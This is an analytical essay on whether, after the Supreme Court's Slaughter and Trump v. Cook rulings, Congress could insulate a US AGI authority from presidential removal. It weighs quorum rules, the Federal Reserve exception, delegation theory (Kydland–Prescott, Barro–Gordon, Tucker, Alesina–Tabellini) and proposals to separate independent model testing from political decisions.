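In Roberts's account, officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters, so voters can hold an official accountable only through their vote for president. That one vote has to cover hundreds of issues, and AI may be a minor one.

Suppose five voters care equally about the economy, immigration and AI. Two of them agree with the challenger on everything. Each of the other three agrees with the challenger on one issue, a different one for each voter, and with the president on the other two. If everyone votes for the candidate they agree with more often, the president wins by three votes to two. Yet on every issue, including AI, three of the five prefer the challenger's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. The president could then claim a mandate for an AI policy that most voters reject, and fire officials for resisting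 it.

Elections also come too late for many AI decisions. The export-control order against Anthropic came twenty-nine months before the next presidential election, and few voters in 2028 will be thinking about it. They would remember a release that caused a disaster, or a ban on a product that millions of people used, for longer, so the prospect of an election probably disciplines presidents best in the most visible cases. It does little to deter them from relying on secret evidence or quietly threatening board members.

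Voters can't fire a second-term president, because the Twenty-second Amendment forbids a third election. The president who dismissed Slaughter was already in a second term. Such a president may still care about the party's next candidate, the midterm elections or a place in history, and Congress can impeach. If elections work mainly by selection, as Fearon thinks, voters may also have chosen someone with sound judgment who doesn't need the threat of losing office. That is a reason to trust a particular president, but it gives the public no control over one who turns out badly.

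Insulation fixes none of these defects. A voter who dislikes what an insulated board has done must wait for the same election, and then wait again for the members' terms to end. At-will removal serves democracy best just after a change of president. If a departing president has filled an AGI board with friends of the industry, and the public has just elected someone who campaigned against them, for-cause protection could let those appointees go on approving models for years. With at-will removal, the new president can dismiss them on the first day.

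A law could in principle let each new president replace the whole board on taking office and then protect the members until the next inauguration. The election result would take effect at once, but the president could not punish a member for a single vote. *Slaughter* rules out this arrangement for an American board with executive power. It still counts against the word "only" in the Court's argument, because it would connect a board to the voters without putting every decision under threat of dismissal.

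### When the power at stake is AGI

The more power an agency has, the more urgent the case for elected control becomes. People may tolerate an unelected commission that polices advertising and still refuse to let one decide whether the country builds AGI. If a release led to a cyberattack or a military crisis, the president would have to deal with it, no matter who had approved the release. If the president could replace reckless members before they voted, the country would also have one more chance to stop an irreversible mistake.

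Some designs might fail even the dissenters' standard. Sotomayor accepts that the Court could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out constitutional duties in war or foreign affairs. A board that licensed commercial models would probably pass that test, but a board that operated the country's most capable military AI and could refuse the commander in chief's orders very likely would not.

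AGI also undermines an assumption that made presidential control look safe, which is that no president could fully exercise it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that total control of the executive branch has only ever existed in legal theory. Nearly three million people work in the bureaucracy, and a president has time for perhaps twenty or thirty major issues. Officials handle the rest, and they may misread an instruction, quietly delay it or never learn what the president wants.

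Rozenshtein argues that AI could close that gap without AGI. The government could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits and organic labels. He points to an early step in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used one of Meta's models to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about leaving their jobs.

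Rozenshtein then turns to the Court's reasoning in earlier cases, where the justices justified presidential control by noting that the whole nation elects the president. If that is what makes an official's decision legitimate, a machine that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions should be extremely democratic. Rozenshtein considers this absurd and concludes that the bureaucracy's friction and professional independence protect the public from tyranny. A defender of the Court could reply that accountability requires a president who actually decides, and that a model's guess about the president's views doesn't count. That seems right, but it implies that obedience alone does not make an agency democratic.

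Most seriously, Rozenshtein expects presidents to be able to flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen, and he doubts that current First Amendment law would stop them. The argument for removal assumes that voters can judge the president freely. If whoever controls the most capable AI can shape that judgment, the power to fire the head of an AGI authority could weaken the vote that is supposed to justify it.

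How much this matters depends on what the authority does. A licensing board has no AI system that a president could use to persuade the public, and insulating the board would not stop a president from using AI elsewhere in the government. A state AGI project is much more dangerous. *The Shareholder President* raises the related worry that a president with full control of the executive branch could use the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel for personal or political ends. A president who could fire the managers of a state AGI project would have similar leverage over the AI systems themselves. Protecting the managers from dismissal would only shift the temptation to misuse those systems to unelected people. Perhaps neither the president nor a board should have sole control of such a project.

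### What Congress can still do

Congress can no longer bar the president from firing members of an American AGI board, but it can make firing them less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present. The Bulwark describes a stronger version that would require members of both parties to be in office before an agency could act. Without such a rule, a law reserving seats for the minority party has little effect, because the president can fire whoever holds them.

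If a five-member board could have at most three members from one party and needed a quorum of four, a president who fired the two minority-party members would leave three loyal members unable to act. That would deter a president who wanted the board to act. But if companies could release models unless the board objected, a president who wanted no regulation would have a reason to fire the two members, because the board could no longer object. If every release needed a license, the same firings would stop all new releases. The Senate could also keep the board below its quorum by refusing to confirm anyone.

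An AGI authority that lost its quorum might have no one able to order a halt during an emergency. Bednar (2026) compares the quorum and voting rules of 76 commissions, finds wide variation, and asks whether losing a quorum may keep the executive branch from meeting its legal duties. A president might also challenge a bipartisan quorum requirement in court, arguing that it effectively limits removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but a rule designed to discourage firings is a more obvious target for a challenge.

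Supermajority voting would force the president's party to win over at least one member of the other party. Congress could require four votes to approve a dangerous model but only three to halt one. The drafters would have to specify four votes rather than four fifths of the members present. Otherwise, a president could fire the opponents and let the remaining three members approve the model unanimously. The drawback is that two members could block a valuable system for bad reasons.

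Since no AGI authority exists yet, Congress could also make its powers expire after, say, four years unless both houses renewed them, an option that came too late for the FTC. A president who wanted to keep those powers would then need Congress's agreement, which reverses the problem that Gorsuch describes. But a deadlocked Congress could let the powers lapse when the country needed them.

The members of a body with much less authority may still have real protection from dismissal. Roberts accepts that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguishes investigating and informing from enforcing the law. An AI testing office that reported to Congress might therefore have members whom the president could not fire. It could tell the public that a model was dangerous, or that the government's case against one was weak, but someone else would have to stop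 a release.

Another option, which Wilf-Townsend prefers, is to use private auditors, though he admits that they can fail badly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and her co-authors found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when factories chose and paid them. When the auditors were randomly assigned, better monitored and paid from a common pool, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Congress could copy that arrangement for AI, but it would still have to leave the final decision to an official whom the president can dismiss. Wilf-Townsend thinks some public control of this kind is desirable as well as legally necessary.

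## Whether an AGI authority could claim the Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court let presidents fire the heads of executive agencies at will, but on the same day it stopped a president from firing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve. If the reasoning that protects Cook also covered an AGI authority, Congress could still create one whose leaders the president could not fire at will.

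The case began in August 2025, when William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence at the same time to get better loan terms. Less than 30 minutes after Pulte posted the accusation, Trump posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he fired her. The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and no president had tried to remove one in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook sued, a district court blocked her removal while the case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

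### What the Court decided

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts refused the request in a five-to-four decision, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter*. The government had argued that only the president can judge what counts as cause. Roberts answered that courts may review the president's judgment, because otherwise governors would have little more protection than at-will employees. He set a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not fully define it. He said judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the governor is really unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

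Cook won on the narrower ground that Trump had given her no proper chance to answer. Roberts relied on decisions from 1901 and 1903 to hold that the president owes a governor notice and a hearing. The hearing can be modest and entirely in writing, as long as the governor gets some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had not decided whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook in the end.

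The government had not disputed that the protection itself was constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas disputed it in his dissent, and Roberts replied that it was valid. The exception to Slaughter therefore rests on a few paragraphs about a question that neither side briefed.

### From the First Bank to the Fed

Roberts starts with the Revolutionary War, when the Continental Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. Congress realized, he writes, that it would have to "tie its own hands", so it gave the job of keeping the currency sound to the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton persuaded the First Congress to charter the First Bank of the United States on similar lines. He wanted private directors because he feared that even a "suspicion" of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit.

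Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, regretted it after the War of 1812, and chartered a Second Bank in 1816. The president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and easily won reelection. The country then went without a central bank through the panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. Congress created the Fed in 1913.

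Roberts concedes that the Fed is more powerful than the early banks. But he thinks the tradition need not be "trapped in amber", and that it is enough for the Fed to follow the same principle of keeping politicians from interfering in monetary policy. In a footnote he declines to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Congress could therefore hardly get around Slaughter by asking the Fed to license AI models, though the Fed could probably still watch for risks that AI poses to the banks it supervises.

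### Objections to the history

Thomas argues that the early banks held no governmental power. They provided banking services and managed their own property, whereas the Fed's Board of Governors writes binding rules, fines companies and bans people from banking. Under Slaughter, those are executive powers. Thomas adds that the Fed's founders were not following an American tradition, since Paul Warburg, whom he calls the architect of the Federal Reserve Act, ridiculed American banking and wanted to copy the German Reichsbank.

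Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, thought the Court should not have reached the question. She asked how history can "support both a categorical rule and a carveout", and whether it might allow exceptions for other agencies. Sotomayor, who would protect the FTC as well as the Fed, raised similar problems in her Slaughter dissent. She agreed that the founders wanted to insulate some government functions from politics, but didn't see why monetary policy should be the only one. The majority also doesn't explain how closely a modern agency must resemble an old bank. The Fed resembles one only loosely, since it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

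Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* argues that Roberts compares the First Bank with the wrong part of the Fed. The bank resembled the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which are privately owned. The Board of Governors is a public commission that cannot lend money or buy assets. Its closest counterpart in the 1790s was the Treasury secretary, who Hamilton thought should be able to check on the bank as often as necessary. The president could fire the Treasury secretary, so the history arguably supports letting the president fire the governors too.

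Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel, who wrote a book on the Fed and Congress, doubt the later history as well. In Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, they describe the 1913 law as a compromise between competing factions, not a tribute to Hamilton. They suspect the justices feared blame for a market crash. Kavanaugh comes close to admitting this when he writes that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

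The critics have the stronger historical argument. The early banks show that Congress could leave the currency partly in private hands, but not that it could protect government officials from the president. Still, five justices accepted the analogy, and anyone defending an insulated AGI authority in court would have to argue from it.

### A commission that licenses models and fines companies

A licensing commission would have the weakest claim, because its work would closely resemble the FTC's. The Supreme Court held in Slaughter that carrying out a law against private parties is executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". That holding would cover the commission Sunstein proposes even if Congress gave it no licensing power.

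The founding era has no good analogue for an independent AGI authority. The nearest is probably the patent board of 1790, which examined inventions and decided whether they deserved patents. Its members were the secretaries of state and war and the attorney general, and the president could fire all three. Rebecca Slaughter's lawyers pointed to other early boards, including one that managed the public debt, but Roberts answered that the president could remove their members too.

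Slaughter leaves an opening for work "of an investigative and informative nature", but a licensing commission could not use it because its inspectors would check whether companies obeyed the law. Roberts treats that kind of investigation as part of the FTC's enforcement work.

Congress might be able to protect the judges who hear licensing appeals, even if the president could dismiss the officials who issue the licenses, because the Court left open whether the president can fire the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Sotomayor doubts that this exception is secure, because the majority also says that agencies exercise executive power when they decide cases. Even if the exception held, a company would appeal if officials wrongly halted its model but would have no reason to appeal if they approved a dangerous one.

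### A body that only measures and reports

A body that only tested models and published the results would have a much better chance of staying insulated from elected control, and it would not need the Fed exception. It could rely on the distinction between informing Congress and enforcing the law, which Roberts took from Buckley v. Valeo (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission.

It is unclear how wide this opening is, because Roberts also calls investigative power "quintessentially executive" elsewhere in Slaughter. The two passages are consistent if the purpose of the investigation matters. Officials would then keep their independence if they studied AI models to help Congress write better laws, but not if they did so to build a case against a company. A power to make companies hand over unreleased models would be a harder case. Sotomayor expects the agencies that lose their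 independence to include the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot fine anyone.

The safest place for an AI testing office is probably inside Congress, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. Congress can remove the head of the GAO by joint resolution, but only for listed causes and after notice and a chance for a hearing. An AI testing office built this way would still answer to elected politicians.

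If Congress gave the office's reports automatic effects, such as banning any model that failed its tests, the law would probably be unconstitutional. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Court struck down a law under which the head of the accountability office calculated spending cuts that the president had to carry out. It held that Congress could not give the power to execute the law to an officer it could remove. The AI testing office would have the same problem if its scores determined which models companies could sell.

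This design has a founding-era parallel. The Coinage Act of 1792 provided for a board, including the chief justice and several cabinet officers, to check once a year that the nation's coins contained the right amount of gold and silver. Like an AI testing office, the board assessed a product that people needed to trust and could not easily test themselves. But the parallel doesn't help much in court, because Roberts maintains that the president could have removed even the chief justice from the board.

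### A board that runs a computing facility or AGI project

A public AGI project resembles the First Bank in form more than any regulator does. The bank was an enterprise with a public purpose, and Hamilton defended its powers by arguing that they "only concern the disposition of its own property". A board that trained models or rented computing time to researchers might describe its work the same way.

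The main difference is ownership. Stockholders chose most of the early banks' directors, while government appointees would make up the board of a fully public project. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), a case about Amtrak, the Court held that a corporation Congress creates for public purposes is part of the government, at least under the First Amendment, if the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The people running a fully public project would probably exercise executive power when they spent federal money and managed federal property. This is less certain than for a licensing commission, because the Court did not define the outer limits of executive power and the project might not regulate anyone. The possible exception for informative work would not cover the project, since building and operating AI systems goes well beyond informing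 Congress.

Congress could follow the historical model more closely by letting private shareholders choose most of the board. Roberts notes that Congress has chartered bodies such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University without giving them governmental power. No elected official, including the president, could fire the directors whom shareholders chose. Investors, who might include the AI companies, would control an AGI project built for the public. The arrangement might satisfy the courts, but it would strengthen most of the democratic objections to the board.

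### Could the exception grow?

Lawyers for an AGI authority would do better to cite Hamilton's reason for insulating the bank than to cite the bank as a precedent. Suppose the authority certifies a model as safe a week after the company's chief executive dines at the White House. The decision may be honest, but hospitals and foreign governments can't be sure, so they may ignore the certificate. They may also ignore the authority's next warning about a rival's model, even if the danger is real. Roberts wrote that the Fed needs "not only the fact of independence but also the appearance of independence", and the same seems true of an official who vouches for AGI.

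The stakes strengthen the argument, because if the justices would not risk a financial crisis, they have at least as much reason to avoid political interference in decisions that could lead to a worse catastrophe. Just Security suggests a broader version of Roberts's principle that would fit an AGI authority, under which some public goals need nonpartisan administration and Congress decides which ones.

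But the opinions make this argument unlikely to succeed. Roberts states his principle only for monetary policy, and his footnote casts doubt on giving even the Fed unrelated powers. He did not exempt the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Sotomayor expects it to lose its protection, even though public confidence and catastrophic stakes are also good reasons to insulate it. Kavanaugh wanted to avoid upsetting an institution that markets already depend on, and nobody yet depends on an AGI authority.

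The votes in Cook also weigh against an AGI authority's claim. Three of the five justices in the majority would have protected the FTC too, so only Roberts and Kavanaugh accept both the general rule and the exception. An AGI authority would need both of their votes unless it won over at least one justice who dissented in Cook. The administration would also contest whether the exception applied, which the government did not do in Cook.

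The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), published a week after the rulings, describes the Fed as the only exception so far. It says the Court might look for founding-era analogues when other officials claim protection, which would weaken an AGI authority's claim because the technology has none. The exception could also change with new justices. Just Security raises the possibility that a later Court could strip the Fed of its protection in stages, or extend the exception until it displaces the rule.

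### Trump's second attempt to remove Cook

Even with the exception, members of an AGI board would not be very safe from removal. Roberts left Trump free to try again to fire Cook with a proper procedure, and Trump soon did. The White House told her that he was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*, and demanded a response, as ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in August. In October, Trump set up a committee to investigate her and scheduled a White House hearing for 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026).

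PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reported that Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" but left open whether she would appear. One of them said she had "no legal obligation" to attend and would not take part without changes, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. The dispute raises the question of how impartial the hearing must be when the president decides, which the Supreme Court did not settle.

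Members of an AGI board might be easier for a president to target than central bankers. Many of the people qualified to serve would have worked for AI companies or owned shares in them, so a president looking for cause to remove a member would have plenty to investigate. Some of those investigations would be justified, which would make the unjustified ones harder to recognize.

### Legal permission and democratic justification

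If the courts did extend the exception, Congress could legally insulate an AGI authority, but it would still need a reason to do so. The arrangement the founding generation accepted for banks doesn't show whether today's voters should give up control over AGI.

The history of the banks also supports insulation less than Roberts suggests. Jackson attacked the Second Bank as a servant of the rich, vetoed its renewal and won reelection. Roberts blames much of the later financial chaos on him, and Thomas complains that this makes the "common people" the antagonists of the story. Roberts may be right about the economics, but the claim that voters chose badly is about results, and extending it to AGI would need separate evidence. Economists' reasons for wanting unelected officials to set interest rates may not apply to decisions about which AI systems to build.

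Sotomayor's view that elected politicians should make this choice is easier to defend on democratic grounds. Binder and Spindel make the related argument that the Fed's autonomy depends on continued support from Congress, the markets and the courts.

The early banks' charters also expired after twenty years, a democratic safeguard that the Fed lacks. Elected politicians had to decide whether to renew each charter, and they renewed neither. The regional Reserve Banks started with twenty-year charters too, until Congress made them permanent in 1927. People who cite the First Bank as a model for an AGI authority should also accept a charter that expires, though twenty years would be far too long for AI.

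## Which AGI decisions may be delegated to unelected officials

A non-majoritarian institution is a public body that holds governing power but that voters don't elect and elected politicians don't directly manage. Courts, central banks and competition authorities are examples. An insulated AGI authority would be another, and whether it could be legitimate depends heavily on which matters it would decide.

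Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, and Majone (1998) both give commitment as the main reason to delegate. A government may be unable to keep a sensible promise unless it hands someone else the power to keep it. Expertise is another reason, since few legislators could judge whether a model can help someone build a bioweapon, but Tucker thinks it is too weak. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he writes that experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. Majone adds in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that politicians already write detailed tax laws with the help of advisers. Delegation can also save legislators time and let them avoid blame, but Majone doubts that this explains why European governments, which once rarely delegated, now do it so often.

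### Promises that governments break

American cities regulated their local water and gas companies in the nineteenth century. A company that had laid its pipes could not move them, so a city could please voters by forcing prices below cost, and companies that foresaw this had reason not to invest. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created utility commissions. Majone cites historians who think the purpose was to stop cities from forcing prices down in this way.

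*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that such problems arise even when officials are well informed and want what the public wants. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it won't build dams there. Once people have built houses there, its best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Each decision is sensible when it is made, but a firm ban on building houses there would have left everyone better off.

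Inflation works similarly in their model. Unemployment falls below its normal level only if inflation is higher than people expected, so a government is tempted to create more inflation than they expect. Workers and companies know this and expect higher inflation from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave the policymaker a loss of (a/2)i² − b(i − e) in each period, where i is inflation, e is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit of a surprise. If a is 1, b is 4 and people expect no inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 4 percent inflation, which gives a loss of −8, or a gain of 8. But people can work this out and will expect 4 percent, so there is no surprise and the loss is 8, compared with zero under a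 binding promise of no inflation.

A policymaker might keep a promise of zero inflation without a law, to protect a reputation. In Barro and Gordon's example, people who have been fooled expect 4 percent inflation in the next period, so a policymaker who cheats gains 8 now and loses 8 later. Anyone who gives the future even slightly less weight than the present will cheat, so nobody will believe a promise of zero. If the policymaker gives next period's losses 90 percent of the weight of today's, the lowest inflation promise people can believe is about 0.2 percent. At half the weight, it is about 1.3 percent. A politician close to an election therefore can't credibly promise inflation as low as an official who expects to be in the job for a decade can.

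Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker resists the temptation to boost employment through inflation but does too little for employment after a large economic shock, so the dislike should have a limit. *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that it is better for the government to give a suitably low inflation target to a bank that weighs inflation and jobs as society does, at least if high unemployment in one period doesn't carry over into the next. This achieves the same discipline without the extra instability in employment.

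Applied to AGI, Rogoff's remedy would be a board of people who fear AI more than the public does. Under a target, Congress would instead state how much risk the country accepts and appoint people to keep risk within that limit. The target is much easier to defend on democratic grounds, provided that someone can check whether the board has met it.

### An incumbent and a risky model

Suppose an incumbent can approve a risky AI model before an election. Releasing it brings society a gain of 10, and the incumbent gets credit for all of it. The release also creates an expected loss of 30, but the incumbent bears only a quarter of that, or 7.5, because most of the damage would come after they have left office. The incumbent approves the model for a net gain of 2.5, although society loses 20. An incumbent would refuse only if they bore more than a third of the loss.

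The incumbent here ignores most of a cost, which is a simpler failure than the one Kydland and Prescott describe. Their policymaker considers the whole future, and they state that the bad result "is not due to myopia". Majone counts both short-sightedness and broken promises as reasons to delegate, but a longer term of office might cure only the short-sightedness.

AI could produce the flood-plain problem too. Suppose a government announces that it will never license a model that fails a safety test. A company sells such a model to hospitals on a provisional permit, and doctors come to rely on it. Withdrawing the model would now harm patients, so even a conscientious government may pay for safeguards and allow its continued use. Companies that expect this will take less care over safety. A board with a reputation for refusing licenses might deter them from doing so.

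A board member might make a better decision than the incumbent about the risky release without being any wiser. A member who would bear the same quarter of the loss but get credit for only 2 of the gain would refuse the model. Incentives can also make a member too cautious. A member who got no credit would refuse a model with a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 5, and society would lose the net gain of 5.

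The example also assumes that everyone accepts the expected loss of 30, which might represent a 1 percent chance of losing 3,000. If the true chance is 0.3 percent, the expected loss is 9 and the release is slightly worthwhile. An incumbent who approves the release because they believe the lower figure isn't being selfish, but voters can't easily distinguish them from one who is. Insulating the decision from elected control can correct bad incentives, but in a dispute about probabilities it only determines whose estimate is used.

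*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while politics runs on shorter timescales. It cites the 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful AI to share safety information with the US government, a requirement that ended when the administration changed. But Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so locking it in would have protected a contested policy from the result of an election. This is a reason to commit only to goals that most people share and will probably keep sharing.

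### Tests for delegation

Majone would let unelected officials pursue efficiency through policies that can leave almost everyone better off, such as stopping companies from fixing prices. He would leave redistribution, which means deciding who gains at whose expense, to elected politicians. The distinction is less clear in practice, since blocking a merger to protect competition may eliminate thousands of jobs in a region. When such side effects are large, Majone wants politicians to resolve the conflict openly.

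Majone likes the German procedure for overriding an independent agency. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it anyway. The minister must first get the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission, and has to weigh the office's findings against the benefits to the whole economy. Because the interference is public, ministers rarely attempt it. Majone thinks independence would be meaningless if politicians could override the agency without consequence, but that the agency would lose its legitimacy if they could hardly ever do so.

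Tucker's conditions are stricter. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them from his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He would let legislators insulate an agency only after wide public debate, and only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Legislators can specify the goal.
- The public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- Governments have trouble committing to the policy.
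- The agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it can judge them.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about values or distribution, or shift political power.
- The legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy.
- Society can give officials enough prestige to make them care about keeping to the goal.

The commitment problem can't justify delegation by itself, because it exists throughout government. The economist Alan Blinder once proposed giving parts of tax policy to an independent body on such grounds. Tucker answers in The Regulatory Review that this reasoning could justify handing almost everything to unelected officials. He considers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau an example of too much delegation. Money and Banking applies his conditions to the Federal Reserve and finds the Fed's work on financial stability harder to oversee than its work on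 inflation, partly because the evidence comes from individual banks and stays confidential. Tests of unreleased AI models would be hard to oversee for the same reason.

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), compare how hard politicians and bureaucrats would try. In their model, the result of a policy is the sum of an official's ability, effort and luck, and the public sees only the total. A politician wants a result good enough for reelection and gains nothing by exceeding it. A bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to colleagues and future employers, and so gains from any improvement in the result.

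Let V be the variance of ability among possible officials and N the variance of luck. If the disutility of effort is half its square and both officials value success equally, the bureaucrat's effort is V/(V + N) and the politician's is 1/√(2π(V + N)). When V and N are both 1, the bureaucrat's effort is 0.5 and the politician's is about 0.28. If V rises to 4 while N stays at 1, a good result is stronger evidence of ability, so the bureaucrat's effort rises to 0.8. The politician's effort drops to 0.18 because reelection now depends more on ability than on effort. If V falls to 0.1, the politician works harder, with effort of 0.38 compared with the bureaucrat's 0.09. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit difficult technical tasks and politicians suit tasks where effort matters more than ability.

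Luck complicates this conclusion for AGI. If V returns to 1 and N rises to 9, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 0.10, below the politician's 0.13. An AGI board might be in that position, because ten years without an incident could be the result of skill, luck or the absence of any real danger. The model also assumes that officials want to impress people who value the public goal, which may not be true of a regulator who hopes to work for an AI company.

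Alesina and Tabellini are more open to delegating redistribution than Majone and Tucker are. A politician dividing a cake among three voters can win by giving half each to two of them and nothing to the third. Voters who don't yet know whether they will be left out would prefer an official required to divide it equally. Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's finding that in India, an independent commission's payments to the states fit the official fairness goals better than a political commission's. But if nobody can write a fair rule in advance, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who at least has to satisfy a majority.

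An earlier version, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), considers which tasks politicians prefer to delegate. They keep those that attract campaign contributions and hand over risky ones, so that someone else takes the blame for failure. Congress might therefore be keen to create an AGI board for decisions it ought to make itself.

### Sorting the tasks

All seven tasks in the table involve a commitment problem, since politicians could gain in the short run from handling any of them badly. The tasks differ in which of Tucker's other conditions they meet.

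| Task | Can legislators set a goal and check it? | Does it involve major choices about values, distribution or power? | Could an insulated body do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | Mostly, because other experts can repeat the tests | Some, in choosing what to test | Yes |
| Investigating incidents | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Setting risk thresholds | Only roughly | Yes | No, but it could turn a threshold into tests |
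| Granting licenses | Yes, if the law sets a threshold | Few, if the criteria are narrow | Yes, if politicians can openly override it |
| Ordering a pause | For a single model | Few for a brief halt, many for a long one | Brief halts only |
| Allocating computing power | Only with a formula | Yes | It could apply the formula |
| Choosing the goals of a state AGI | No | Yes | No |

Even an office that only measures AI models needs protection from political interference, because a government that has praised a model or put it into military use has a motive to delay or suppress a bad result. Investigators need protection for the same reason, particularly when the government's own AI has failed. Another body should impose any penalties, because companies will reveal less to investigators who can fine them.

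Setting a risk threshold means weighing competing values, so it falls to politicians. In Britain, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to reach it. Tucker has suggested giving financial regulators a similar target, a limit on how often a severe crisis should happen. Congress could likewise require that an approved model have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths, and let the board decide which test scores meet that limit.

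The central-bank analogy fits AGI risk badly even after politicians have decided how much risk to accept, because nobody can observe the annual probability of a disaster the way they can look up the inflation rate. If the real risk were 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times the limit, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without a disaster, which would make the board's record look perfect. Congress would have to judge the board by less direct evidence, such as near misses and whether its predictions about new models came true.

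Favoritism is most tempting in licensing, because each decision helps or hurts a company that politicians know by name. If the law set a threshold, a board could decide these cases by fairly narrow criteria. A statute that told it to license models "in the public interest" would leave the board to make the value judgments. Because a license can also affect jobs, competition and defense, there is a good argument for an override like the German minister's.

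A pause is harder to delegate because it presents the most severe commitment problem and the board has the least authority to impose it. An incumbent under pressure from voters, companies and a rival country may be unable to stop. But a year without new models could delay medicines, eliminate jobs and weaken the armed forces, and unelected officials have no special right to make that trade-off. Tucker wants legislators to decide in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in an emergency, with only elected politicians able to extend those powers. Under such a rule, the board could halt one model for thirty days, but a longer or broader halt would need a vote.

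Supporters of a pause may object that the vote returns the decision to the incumbent who gains 10 from a release. Congress could reduce the temptation to release by making a pause continue until legislators voted to end it. It would then be choosing, publicly and in advance, to keep the pause in place if legislators deadlocked.

Allocating computing power means deciding whether a hospital, a university or the army gets scarce machines. The Indian example suggests that unelected officials could do this fairly if Congress gave them a formula, such as reserving half the computing power for university research and allocating it in order of scientific merit. Without a formula, they would decide whose problems matter. If AI did much of the economy's work, they would also distribute wealth and political power, a role Tucker rules out for any independent agency.

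Choosing the goals of a state AGI fails nearly every test for delegation. Officials would have no agreed goal to pursue, because the goal is what has to be chosen. Outside experts have no record of similar choices to learn from, and the result could change who holds power for decades. That doesn't mean a president should choose alone. A temporary majority would be tempted to build its own preferences into a system that might outlast it. This looks more like a constitutional question, for which many countries require a supermajority or a referendum.

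### Separating measurement from decisions

*Slaughter* stops Congress from insulating a federal licensing board, even if the board passes these tests. A few days after the ruling, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposed to "insulate the facts instead" in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He would separate the technical work of measuring AI systems from the political work of deciding what to do about them. Elected and accountable institutions would decide how safe is safe enough and when to impose a fine or a halt.

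CAISI, the government's model-testing office, would set measurement standards and publish its findings. Private testers, which Freedman calls independent verification organizations, would compete to examine models against thresholds set by Congress or regulators. Testers would lose their accreditation if they stopped being independent. Freedman thinks a reputation for accuracy would last longer than a legal protection that the next president or Court could remove. He reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills on independent verification.

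Wilf-Townsend expects such testers to be only partly insulated. Politicians would still grant and review their licenses but couldn't direct their daily work. Long contracts, which officials could end only through a formal process, would slow any retaliation but also weaken public control. He also sees practical advantages in private testers, who can pay more than the civil service and change their methods faster than an agency that takes years to write a rule.

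Accreditation is the weak point because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and an administration that disliked a tester's results could press CAISI to declare that the tester had lost its independence. Congress could make this harder by requiring a hearing and allowing an appeal to the courts, or by letting several states accredit testers too.

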